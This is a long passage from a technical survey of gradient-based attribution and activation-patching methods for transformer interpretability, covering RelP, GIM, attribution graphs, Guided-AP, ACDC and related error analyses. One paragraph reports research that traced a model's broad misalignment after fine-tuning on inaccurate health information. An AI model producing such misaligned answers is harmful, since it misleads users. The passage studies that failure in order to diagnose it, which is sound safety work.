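| GPT-2 small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
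| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gains were large for the residual stream and mostly large for MLP outputs. For attention outputs they were small in most models, because attribution patching already did well there. The weakest results came from the largest model, Qwen2-7B, where RelP's highest correlation was 0.62. No other model in the test had more than 3 billion parameters, so we can't tell whether its size is responsible.

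Some of the gain for MLPs may come from a single layer. Nanda found that the first MLP in GPT-2 small largely extends the token vectors, and that later layers use its output instead of the token itself. Patching this MLP swaps one word for another, a large and abrupt change. The plots for GPT-2 small show a clear improvement at this layer, and if its effects are among the largest, this layer could account for much of the higher correlation.

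A correlation also does not measure scale, so a method whose estimates were all half the true effect would still score 1. The test covered only whole layer outputs and whole residual-stream states, so it does not show whether RelP finds the individual heads and neurons that attribution patching misses. The experiments always applied the rules together, so they do not isolate each rule's contribution.

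For GPT-2 and Pythia, RelP's coefficients are the true gradients of an altered network in which every normalization factor and every Φ(x) keeps its value from the base run. The altered network has the same activations as the original on the base prompt, and attention is its only remaining nonlinearity. RelP therefore estimates the effect of a patch in the altered network, and the high correlations show that this estimate was a good substitute for Δ on one task. The interpretation is less direct for models with gated MLPs, because halving the gradient averages the estimated effects through the two factors of the product, and no single patch corresponds to that average.

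Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to choose learned features for subject–verb agreement circuits in Pythia-70M. These circuits preserved about as much of the model's behaviour as ones chosen by integrated gradients with ten steps, and RelP needed only one backward pass to find them. However, someone has to choose suitable rules for the operations in each new architecture.

### GIM and changes to several attention scores

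RelP was designed to better estimate the effect of a single patch. Edin and colleagues developed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts of the model together. GIM starts from self-repair inside an attention head, where suppressing the attention score of one position shifts attention to other positions with the same information.

With Aₖ for the attention weight on position k and gₖ for the metric's slope with respect to it, as before, the gradient with respect to the score of position j is

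∂M/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ · Σₖ Aₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

Positions with the same information as position j drop out of the sum because their slopes are equal. Edin and colleagues prove that if gₖ is the same at every position with a weight above some threshold ε, the gradient for any of those positions is at most

ε · Aⱼ · Σ |gⱼ − gₖ|,

where the sum covers the positions below the threshold.

Suppose a head puts weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, and the metric is the head's output, 0.98. Suppressing the first score moves nearly all of its attention to the second position, so the output falls by only 0.019. Suppressing the first two scores together makes it fall by 0.98. The gradient with respect to the first score is 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01, which correctly reflects how little this score matters by itself.

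GIM's softmax rule divides the scores by a temperature of 2 before computing the derivative, while the forward pass keeps the original weights. In the example, the weights used for the derivative become 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092, which gives the third position more weight and raises the gradient to 0.021. The rule is a heuristic and does not compute the joint effect. Edin and colleagues developed it by trial and error and chose the temperature using one model, Gemma 2 2B, on two datasets.

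Redundancy of this kind was common among the most influential 1% of attention weights. A case counted as redundant if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal slopes. Every input contained such cases, on average between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, suppressing the two largest scores together had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each one separately. The softmax rule came closer to the joint effect than the ordinary gradient did.

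GIM has two further rules. It holds normalization factors constant, and it halves the gradient at three products: attention weights with values, queries with keys, and the two factors of a gated MLP. To see what each rule contributed, Edin and colleagues removed them one at a time and scored the importance of input tokens for five models on six text-classification datasets. Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction falls when the highest-scoring tokens are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those tokens remain, so lower is better. Averaging the published scores over all 30 combinations gives:

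| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax rule | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without constant normalization factors | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The softmax rule, which GIM introduced, made the least difference, and most of the benefit came from the two rules that earlier methods already had. Halving may have helped so much partly because these tests replaced tokens with a blank space, which is a much bigger change than switching to a matched prompt. Edin and colleagues expect the results to carry over to circuits because the gradients are the same, but they did not repeat the test there. On circuits, the full method had the highest average score on one of the two measures in a public benchmark.

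### GIM on single heads

Zhang and Wang compared GIM and plain attribution patching with exact patches of single attention heads, and GIM was less accurate in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI, GIM raised the error for the five most important heads from 18.1% to 54.7% in GPT-2 small and from 19.8% to 30.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. The exception was the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, where the error fell from 44.1% to 41.4%.

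A difference in scale can't explain all of this, because the rankings were also worse. GIM found fewer of the true top five or top ten heads in 17 of 18 comparisons. For factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, the share of the true top five it found dropped from 46.2% to 24.4%.

Zhang and Wang conclude that accuracy for single components and faithfulness of circuits are separate goals. The two can conflict when two heads form an OR gate. Each head has an NIE of zero, so zero is the right score for a single patch, but a circuit chosen with such scores would leave out both heads. Circuit tests remove many edges at once, so a method that gives both heads a high score does better on these tests and worse on single-head tests.

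Halving is a second possible explanation, unrelated to redundancy. If a patch changes the values a head moves but not its attention weights, the head's output changes linearly and the ordinary gradient through that step is exact, but GIM still halves it. An effect that passes through the values of two later attention blocks therefore shrinks to a quarter, while an effect that goes straight to the output keeps its full size. This changes the ranking of the heads as well as the size of their scores. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse when a component feeds mainly one side of a product.

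It is unclear how much of the complete GIM method Zhang and Wang tested when they found evidence against it. They describe their version as the public code's change to the softmax's backward pass and do not mention the other two rules. In a separate comparison on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. Both results can be correct if GIM improves the estimate for a typical head but worsens it for the few most important heads.

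The causal effect that a GIM score estimates is hard to identify. The softmax rule is meant to estimate the effect of jointly changing all the attention scores that could compensate for one another. But a real patch to an early component changes some of those scores and not others, and Edin and colleagues say they "naively assumed" that it would always affect all of them. Patching several heads together would be a better benchmark than patching one, though researchers would still have to specify which heads.

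### Freezing attention patterns

The AH-rule, which RelP's experiments did not include, goes further than GIM by holding every attention weight constant. Each head then moves a fixed mixture of values between positions, so its output is linear in those values. The resulting score is the effect of a patch that cannot change where any later head attends.

Freezing attention in the backward pass would miss much of the IOI circuit. S-inhibition head 8.6 works mainly through the queries of the name movers. The estimate of that effect is zero by construction when attention is frozen, and the heads that supply 8.6 with its signal also lose most of their estimated importance. Edin and colleagues avoid freezing attention for this reason.

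Holding attention weights and normalization factors constant simplifies the transformer, leaving the MLPs as its only nonlinear part before the logits. If something linear could replace the MLPs too, no approximation error would remain.

### Attribution graphs and replacement models

Attribution graphs come close to this by replacing the MLPs with a learned substitute. The substitute is based on the transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed. A transcoder is a wider MLP trained to imitate an original one with only a few of its units active at a time. Each unit is a feature, and researchers can often say what it responds to.

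In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the MLP outputs and penalises many active features. They built cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

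The next steps apply to a single prompt:

1. Run the original model and store its attention weights, normalization factors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction, and add a constant error term that makes up the difference from the true output.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their stored values.
4. Pick a target feature and run a backward pass from its input. Stop the gradient at every MLP, so that it travels only along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads.
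5. Multiply each earlier feature's activation by its gradient to get the weight of the edge between the two.

The edge weight is aₛ·w, where aₛ is the source feature's activation and w is the gradient, and it is computed without a second prompt. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Because everything between the two features is linear, setting the source to zero while holding all other features fixed would lower the target's input by exactly the edge weight.

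The edges are exact only for this direct step. A feature is active only when its input exceeds a threshold. Suppose a target feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 1.0 from one feature and 0.4 from the others, giving it an activation of 1.4. Removing the first feature lowers the input by 1.0, as the edge predicts, but the remaining 0.4 is below the threshold, so the activation drops to zero instead of 0.4. Effects that pass through several features can therefore differ from what the edges predict.

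More importantly, the original model may not work in the same way as its substitute. With the error terms included, the two have identical activations and outputs on the chosen prompt, but this is true by construction, so it is not evidence about mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may differ elsewhere.

Without the error terms or the freezing, the best substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text, because the researchers excluded easy prompts and kept only those on which the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence.

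Intervening on the original model is a more direct check. Ameisen and colleagues changed its activations in the direction of a feature and compared the resulting changes in other features and the output with the graph's predictions. They describe the results as "generally qualitatively consistent", with some deviations. This supports using a graph to predict which features will respond and in which direction, but not treating its edge weights as accurate measurements of effects in the original model, even though they are exact for the substitute.

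Freezing attention also means that the graph cannot show how a token affects where the model attends. In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for saying each word's first letter. In the graph, "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends.

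Training a transcoder for each model takes a lot of computation, and some researchers build graphs without one. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP, a set of LRP rules for transformers, to study why small language models fail on standard benchmarks. Each node in their graphs is the whole residual stream state at one layer and position. They packed many target nodes into one batch, which let them process prompts from an agent benchmark that averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

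Their metric was the logit of the wrong token the model chose minus the logit of an alternative that would have put it back on track. They found a suitable pair of tokens for about a fifth of 926 failures, and report that the scores were informative for some of these but not others. Because there is no second prompt, each score is an activation multiplied by a coefficient. It is a share of the logit difference under the chosen rules, and it predicts the effect of an intervention only as far as those rules match what the model does when the state is removed.

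## Checking and correcting estimates with exact patches

Researchers can check any component's gradient estimate with a single exact patch, whichever method they used to calculate it. Nanda therefore suggested using the estimates as a search heuristic and patching only the N components with the largest estimates. Kramár and colleagues call this patching step verification. Newer work also uses exact patches to correct the estimates for unpatched components.

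### Ranking first, patching second

Patching the top N components exactly identifies the false positives among them but doesn't test for false negatives further down the list. Even if the last few patches all have tiny effects, a later component may have a large one, because the list is ranked by estimated effects rather than true effects.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found that the top 20 heads by gradient estimate included 19 of the true top 20. The missing one, head 4.11, ranked 27th by gradient, so patching only the top 20 would miss it. Also patching the components with high reliability scores would have found it.

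Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI used a similar two-stage search on learned features in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. Their feature dictionaries typically have 2 million entries, too many to test separately. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts, used gradients to estimate how much each feature favoured the misaligned answer, and kept the top 100.

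They then tested each of the 100 features by steering, which means adding the feature to the model's activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model writes new answers. GPT-5 graded the results. More of these features changed the behaviour than in a comparison set of 100 features, which were chosen because their activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

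The gradient approximated the effect of setting a feature to its average value, and steering is a different intervention. A feature may be able to cause misaligned answers when steered without having caused the 35 that the researchers collected, and the reverse is also possible. The steering test therefore shows which features can control the behaviour, but a feature that fails it is not necessarily a false positive.

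### Measuring the cost of a search

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues compared search methods by the compute each needs to find the K largest effects, measured in forward passes. The total is the compute used for the estimates plus the number of exact patches needed to reach all K effects when working down the list ranked by estimate. A perfect ranking would need K patches.

Suppose the estimates take as much compute as four forward passes, and they rank the three most important components 1st, 2nd and 40th. If we then patch components in ranked order, at one pass each, finding the top component takes 5 passes in total, the top two 6, and the top three 44. Nearly all of those 44 passes are due to one false negative, the component ranked 40th.

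To summarise a curve of such costs, the researchers divided each cost by K and took a geometric mean of the ratios, weighting each by 1/K. This gives each order of magnitude of K about the same influence. In the example, the three ratios are 5, 3 and 14.7, and their weighted mean is 5.3, so the search has about five times the cost of a perfect one.

They tested four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The components were either neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, with a separate component for every token position. The metric was the negative log probability of the right next token, and all the main experiments used noising. There were five sets of prompts:

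- the pair about Barcelona and Beijing
- one IOI pair, in which "Ashley gave a drink to" replaces "Michael gave a drink to"
- two unrelated passages from a collection of training text
- 120 IOI pairs built from six names
- 100 pairs in which the model has to choose between "a" and "an", as in "pick up a pear"

### Searching in groups

The alternatives to gradients patch many components at once. Blocks randomly assigns components to groups of equal size, patches each group, and then tests the members of the most influential groups first. Hierarchical search nests small groups inside larger ones and splits the most influential group into three at each stage. If only one component in a million mattered, hierarchical search would find it in about 39 runs. But real groups contain many small effects, and two large effects with opposite signs can cancel if they are in the same group.

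Subsampling patches a new random set of components in each run. A component's estimate is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. Suppose components A and B have effects of 5 and 1, and these effects are additive. Patching A alone, B alone, both and neither gives effects of 5, 1, 6 and 0. The average is 5.5 with A and 0.5 without it, so the estimate for A is 5, which matches its effect.

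Attribution patching found the largest effects with fewer runs than any of these methods, and AtP\*, which adds the softmax correction and GradDrop, did better still. Both were only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages, so their success did not depend on closely matched prompts. When Kramár and colleagues required only 90% of the top K, the results showed that AtP\*'s false negatives were a small minority of the important components.

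Their recommendations depend on the type of component and the number of prompt pairs:

| Components | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values and head outputs | AtP\* | Attribution patching with the softmax correction |
| Neurons, after the activation function | AtP\* | Ordinary attribution patching |
| Whole layers or groups of layers | Exact patches, or Blocks if there are too many | Exact patches, or subsampling if there are too many |

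The last row is a judgement about components the experiments did not cover. The other rows apply best to settings like the ones tested. Because the experiments compared only rankings, someone who needs the size of an effect still has to patch the component.

Verification over many prompt pairs takes a lot of compute, because each component needs a patch on every pair. Checking 1,000 components on 100 pairs takes 100,000 runs. The compute for blocks and hierarchical search also grows with the number of pairs. Subsampling avoids this by drawing a random prompt pair for each random set of components, so each run contributes to the average over both components and prompts.

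### A limit on what the search missed

Kramár and colleagues also use subsampling to put an upper limit on the size of any single effect that verification missed. They set aside the components with the largest estimates and patch random sets of the rest.

For one component, let D be the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. Let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of sets of each kind, and s₊ and s₋ the standard deviations of their effects. To test whether the component's true effect could be as large as θ, they calculate

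t = (θ − |D|) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋).

This is Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. A large t means that an effect of size θ would rarely produce a difference as small as D. If D is 0.02 and the standard error (the denominator) is 0.01, then with many samples the test rules out effects above about 0.043 with 99% confidence.

To test all the remaining components together, the researchers take the largest p-value among them and find the smallest θ at which it is below 1%. They don't need the stricter threshold that usually guards against false alarms across thousands of tests. If some component does have an effect of θ or more, the method can wrongly rule it out only if that component's own p-value falls below 1%, which happens at most 1% of the time. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) gives the same reason for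 leaving the threshold unadjusted whenever a conclusion requires every test to be significant, and notes that such tests have low statistical power.

The low power matters in practice. If effects are additive and every set uses the same prompt pair, the standard error is √(Σe²/m), where m is the number of sets and e is the effect of each of the other components. Suppose a million components remain, each with an effect of 0.001, positive or negative. The sum is 1, so 10,000 sets give a standard error of 0.01. The largest of a million noisy estimates will be about five standard errors from zero by chance, and 99% confidence adds another 2.3. The upper limit is then about 0.07, which is 70 times the size of any true effect.

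That may still be useful, since it rules out a large miss with 1% of the runs that exhaustive patching would take. The gradient ranking should come first because setting aside the components with large effects removes most of Σe² from the formula, and with it most of the noise.

In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues calculated limits for everything outside the top 1,024 components. In one case, the procedure found the largest false negative reasonably early. In another, which had no large false negative, the limit kept falling as they added runs. The test assumes that the set effects are roughly normally distributed. They found that this tended to be true but noted that a bootstrap, which resamples the measured effects, may be more reliable.

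### When set effects do not add up

The limit also depends on additivity, the assumption that patching a set changes the metric by the sum of its members' separate effects. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) uses a sum of component scores to predict the effect of disabling many components, but acknowledges that there is no obvious reason to expect this to work in such nonlinear models.

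Suppose that patching components i and j together changes the metric by σᵢⱼ more than the sum of their separate effects. If each set includes each component with probability p, component j is present in a fraction p of the sets that contain i. The expected estimate for i is therefore

Δᵢ + p·Σⱼ σᵢⱼ.

Kramár and colleagues used values of 0.01 and 0.03 for p because they found that larger ones consistently did worse. But interactions can bias the estimate even when p is this small, because a component in a large model can interact with thousands of others. If its effect is 0.4 and its interactions sum to −40, its expected estimate at p = 0.01 is zero. More runs would make the researcher more confident of the wrong answer, and the upper limit could fall below the true effect.

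When components interact, the estimate describes a component's average effect across random backgrounds in which some other components have changed too. Economists and machine learning researchers use such averages deliberately. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) uses the same estimator to measure how much each training example contributes to a model's performance, drawing every possible subset with equal probability. Reusing each subset for all n examples reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of n compared with estimating each value separately. However, *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) points out that the estimates can be noisy because the value of a whole subset is usually much larger than the difference one member makes.

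### One correction for a whole prompt

In verification, each exact patch replaces one estimate. The difference between the two is the estimate's error, which can also help correct the estimates for other components if their errors are similar. Zhang and colleagues based their method, Guided-AP, on this idea. In this respect it resembles the statistical method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which uses a small set of accurate measurements to correct the bias in an average of many machine predictions.

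For a single prompt pair, Guided-AP works as follows, with a total of 256 exact patches per layer:

1. Estimate every component's effect from the gradient.
2. Sort the components by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and choose eight at random from each group. These 64 are the pilot.
3. Patch the pilot exactly and calculate each error, the exact effect minus the estimate.
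4. Spend the other 192 patches on the largest estimates outside the pilot.
5. Add the median pilot error to the estimate of every component that remains unpatched.

The following example has eight components and a budget of four patches.

| Component | Estimate | Exact effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 2.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
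| E | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| F | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| G | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| H | −0.15 | −0.12 | 0.03 |

Verification alone would patch A, B, C and H, which have the largest estimates, and leave a total error of 0.18 in the other four. If Guided-AP instead draws C, D and G as its pilot and uses the last patch on A, the unpatched components have a total error of 0.20 before correction. Adding the median pilot error of 0.05 to the estimates for B, E, F and H reduces their total error to 0.06.

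The method uses the median because a few components have very large errors. If the pilot were A, D and G, the median error would still be 0.05, but the mean would be 0.23. Adding the mean would make every remaining estimate worse. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, correcting with the median reduced the error on IOI by 17.3% compared with verification alone, while correcting with the mean reduced it by only 5.0%.

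The pilot must also represent the components that will receive the correction. Zhang and colleagues took the median error of the 256 components with the largest estimates and added it to the estimates for the rest. This increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it for IOI in Gemma-2-9B.

### What the pilot gains

The main test compared Guided-AP with verification alone at the same runtime, using every neuron in three layers of each model. The table shows the reduction in average absolute error.

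| Model | IOI | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

On each task in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had the lower error for at least 96 of the 100 prompts, even though at least three quarters of a layer's errors had the same sign in only about half of the combinations of prompt and layer. The error reductions for Gemma-2-9B fell to 10–23% when the researchers scored the same estimates against measurements made at higher numerical precision, but returned to 16–25% when they repeated the pilot at that precision.

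The error was already small before these reductions. On 30 of the IOI prompts, verification alone left an error of 1.29% of the total effect, and Guided-AP left 0.95%. Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the accuracy required. To get the IOI error below 1%, verification alone needed 2,416 patches and 16.4 seconds per layer, while Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds. For subject–verb agreement, verification without a pilot needed only 32 patches and 0.4 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.25 seconds. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target with an error of 1.20%.

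The correction also does little to find false negatives, because it adds the same number to every unpatched estimate and so cannot identify a component whose effect the gradient missed. Both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects anyway. A shared error matters more when adding up thousands of small estimates, because it accumulates, whereas random errors would partly cancel.

### Errors that recur across prompts

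Over many prompts, Guided-AP can learn a separate correction for each component. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model and task, they made 1,600 exact patches on 50 calibration prompts and calculated each patched head's mean error. They then added that mean error to the head's average estimate over 100 new prompts, on which they made no exact patches.

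On factual completion, the correction reduced the error in the average effects by 75% for Qwen3-8B and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B. The calibration covered only 13% and 18% of the heads, respectively, which fits the earlier finding that a few components account for most of the error. Using the same 1,600 measurements directly as estimates of the average effects gave errors 5.8 to 14.9 times as large. A head's effect can vary a lot between prompts even when the error in its estimate is fairly stable, so a few measurements capture the error more accurately than the effect.

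The correction did not clearly improve the estimates for subject–verb agreement, and it increased the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.2, a correction of 0.3 leaves an error of 0.1, but a correction of 0.5 or −0.1 leaves 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues think the IOI result comes from how they chose the calibration patches. On each prompt, they patched the heads with the largest estimates. Suppose a head's error is 0.4 on the quarter of prompts where its estimate is large, and −0.1 on the rest. Its average error is 0.025. But if the head is patched only when its estimate is large, the correction will be 0.4, and the remaining average error will be 0.375 in magnitude, fifteen times what it was. Choosing the calibration patches at random would avoid this bias,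 but would use many of them on heads with little error to correct.

### Choosing what to check

Calibration can also help decide which components to patch on each new prompt. This choice depends on the expected size of the error that remains after correction, while the correction itself also depends on the error's sign. Suppose head X has an error of +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, while head Y always has an error of +1. A constant correction removes Y's error completely but doesn't help with X, whose average error is zero, so the exact patches should go to X.

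Guided-AP fits a separate model to predict this size from the head's identity and its current estimate. The researchers left the estimates uncorrected in these experiments because the calibration patches were not representative. The table shows the change in error compared with patching the heads with the largest estimates. It assumes 16 patches per prompt and spreads the computation used for calibration over a projected 10,000 prompts.

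| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 12% lower | 29% higher |
| Factual completion | 20% higher | 18% higher |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3% lower | 2% lower |

The learned method did worst on factual completion, where errors recur but the largest estimates also have the largest errors. Ranking by estimate size therefore finds most of the large errors without calibration, while the learned method uses some of its patches for calibration and has fewer left to check estimates.

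An alternative version learns from curvature instead of exact patches. A joint Hessian-vector product mixes each component's own curvature with its interactions, but multiplying each component's shift by a random +1 or −1 makes the interaction terms average to zero. In the AND gate, for example, M's result is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its average is zero, which is correct. With 128 patches per prompt, this version reduced the error on factual completion by 31–35%. Its correction to the average effects was weaker, at 46%, because curvature at the starting point is only part of the error.

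Calibration takes time, so it is worthwhile only in long analyses. Zhang and colleagues project that correcting average effects makes up for the time spent on calibration after 527 to 2,744 prompts in the cases where it helps. Learning what to check, with 16 patches per prompt, takes 1,900 to 24,000 prompts to do the same. They extrapolated both ranges, which include the curvature version, from measured runtimes and the errors on 100 test prompts. For a study of 100 prompts, patching the largest estimates was better in every case.

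Learned selection can reduce the average error and still make the list of important components worse. In one IOI setting in Qwen3-8B, the curvature version reduced the error by 11% but found 97.0% of the ten largest effects, down from 99.2%.

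## From single components to circuits

Researchers often score components to choose a circuit, a subset of components or edges that they claim carries out a behaviour. They test a circuit by patching everything outside it at once, so even perfectly accurate scores for single patches can lead to a poor circuit.

### Choosing and testing a circuit

The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Score every edge and average the scores over many prompt pairs.
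2. Sort the edges by score and keep the top k.
3. Run the clean prompt with every other edge patched to its corrupted value.
4. Compare the metric with its value in the full model.

Let m(C) be the metric when only the circuit C stays unpatched, m(N) the metric for the full model, and m(∅) the metric when every edge is patched. Faithfulness is then

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

If the logit difference is 3.5 in the full model, −0.5 with everything patched and 2.7 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness f is (2.7 − (−0.5))/(3.5 − (−0.5)) = 3.2/4 = 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out edges that lower the logit difference.

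Keeping the top k edges would be the best choice if the effects of patching them were additive. Sorting by signed score keeps the edges that help most, while sorting by absolute score also keeps harmful ones.

### Removing edges one at a time

An earlier method removes edges using exact patches. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It starts with the full model and works backwards from the output. For each edge, it does the following:

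1. Patch the edge, along with all the edges already removed.
2. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the new output.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand. The search needs a run for every edge it tests. (The preprint by Syed and colleagues describes the number of runs as growing exponentially with the number of components, but ACDC tests each edge only once, so it grows roughly with the square.)

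Because ACDC tests each edge after removing others, it can detect some backup edges that patching one edge at a time misses. If two edges form an OR gate, ACDC removes the first, then keeps the second because removing it too would change the output.

ACDC's result also depends on the order in which it tests edges. Suppose a model chooses between two names with a logit difference of 3.56, and two edges each contribute 1 to that difference. Patching either one first raises the KL divergence by 0.019, and then patching the other raises it by another 0.088, because the divergence is nearly flat around the full model's output. With a threshold of 0.05, ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other, although the two are equally important. Small increases in divergence can also accumulate, since the threshold applies to each removal separately.

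Conmy and colleagues found that the order in which ACDC tests a node's parents changed the results in one experiment. ACDC missed the negative name movers in the IOI task when it used the logit difference, because patching a harmful head improves that metric. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

### Gradient scores against ACDC

In 2023, Syed and colleagues tested whether edge attribution patching (EAP) could replace this search. They kept the k edges with the largest absolute scores and compared the results with circuits that researchers had found by hand for IOI, greater-than and a docstring task. In the docstring task, a small attention-only model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

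The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is larger when a method better separates the reference circuit's edges from other edges. EAP had the largest area on the IOI and greater-than tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the docstring task.

The scores themselves were much less accurate than this success suggests. On the docstring task, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line was

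exact effect = 0.531 × estimate − 0.049.

The slope is low mainly because the estimates are scattered. Syed and colleagues interpret it to mean that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but this doesn't follow. The slope equals the correlation times the standard deviation of the exact effects, divided by that of the estimates. The correlation is √0.27, or 0.52, so the two standard deviations must be almost equal. Still, some of the largest estimates were too large.

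### How inaccurate scores can give good circuits

The good circuits and the poor scores come from different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Syed and colleagues measured the weak correlation on the docstring task, where EAP performed worse than ACDC. They did not run exact patches for IOI or greater-than because this would have taken too much computation, so EAP's scores may have been more accurate on those tasks, where it outperformed ACDC.

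Choosing a circuit also requires less accuracy than measuring an effect. On IOI, the EAP scores had a standard deviation of 0.14 for edges in the reference circuit and 0.008 for the others. Only six edges outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Because this gap is so large, many scores could be wrong by a factor of two and still fall on the same side of the cut-off.

For attention heads, gradient estimates also identify the top components more reliably than they rank the rest. Zhang and Wang report Kendall rank correlations between gradient estimates and exact effects ranging from 0.35 to 0.72. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.35 means the estimates put only about two thirds of head pairs in the right order. But on IOI in GPT-2 small, the estimates identified 19 of the top 20 heads.

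The reference circuits are also uncertain. The IOI circuit has 1,041 edges, and Conmy and colleagues think the people who found these circuits probably included some unnecessary edges and missed some important ones. A method scores worse if it finds a real edge that is missing from the reference. The comparison also shows only that EAP agreed with the references more often than ACDC did, and ACDC makes errors even though it uses exact patches.

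On the docstring task, running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone. Syed and colleagues recommend this order, which means ACDC doesn't have to test every edge in the model.

### Why single effects do not predict the effect of a set

More accurate scores would not remove the problem that effects fail to add up. Let E(S) be the drop in the metric when a researcher patches a set S of components in the clean run. For two components A and B,

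E({A, B}) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B),

where xINT is the cross-interaction between the two. It can have either sign:

| Arrangement | NIE of A | NIE of B | Effect of patching both | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain: A acts only through B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The chain has a cross-interaction even if every step in it is linear, because patching A and patching B remove the same signal.

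Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general version, in which every subset T of two or more components in S can add its own term:

E(S) = Σ NIE(i) + Σ xINT(T).

For 26 heads, the second sum has about 67 million terms. Measuring NIE, PIE and INT for each head does not reveal any of them. INT describes how a head interacts with the rest of the model on a different prompt, not the interactions among patched heads that xINT describes.

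Their measurements in GPT-2 small show how large the cross-interaction can be. They patched heads at every position on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs with three-name corruption:

| Heads patched | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the hand-found circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Patching all the heads did less damage than patching the circuit alone, on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but once the circuit is patched, patching them too raises the logit difference by about 1.1, so their clean outputs must have been pushing the model towards the wrong name.

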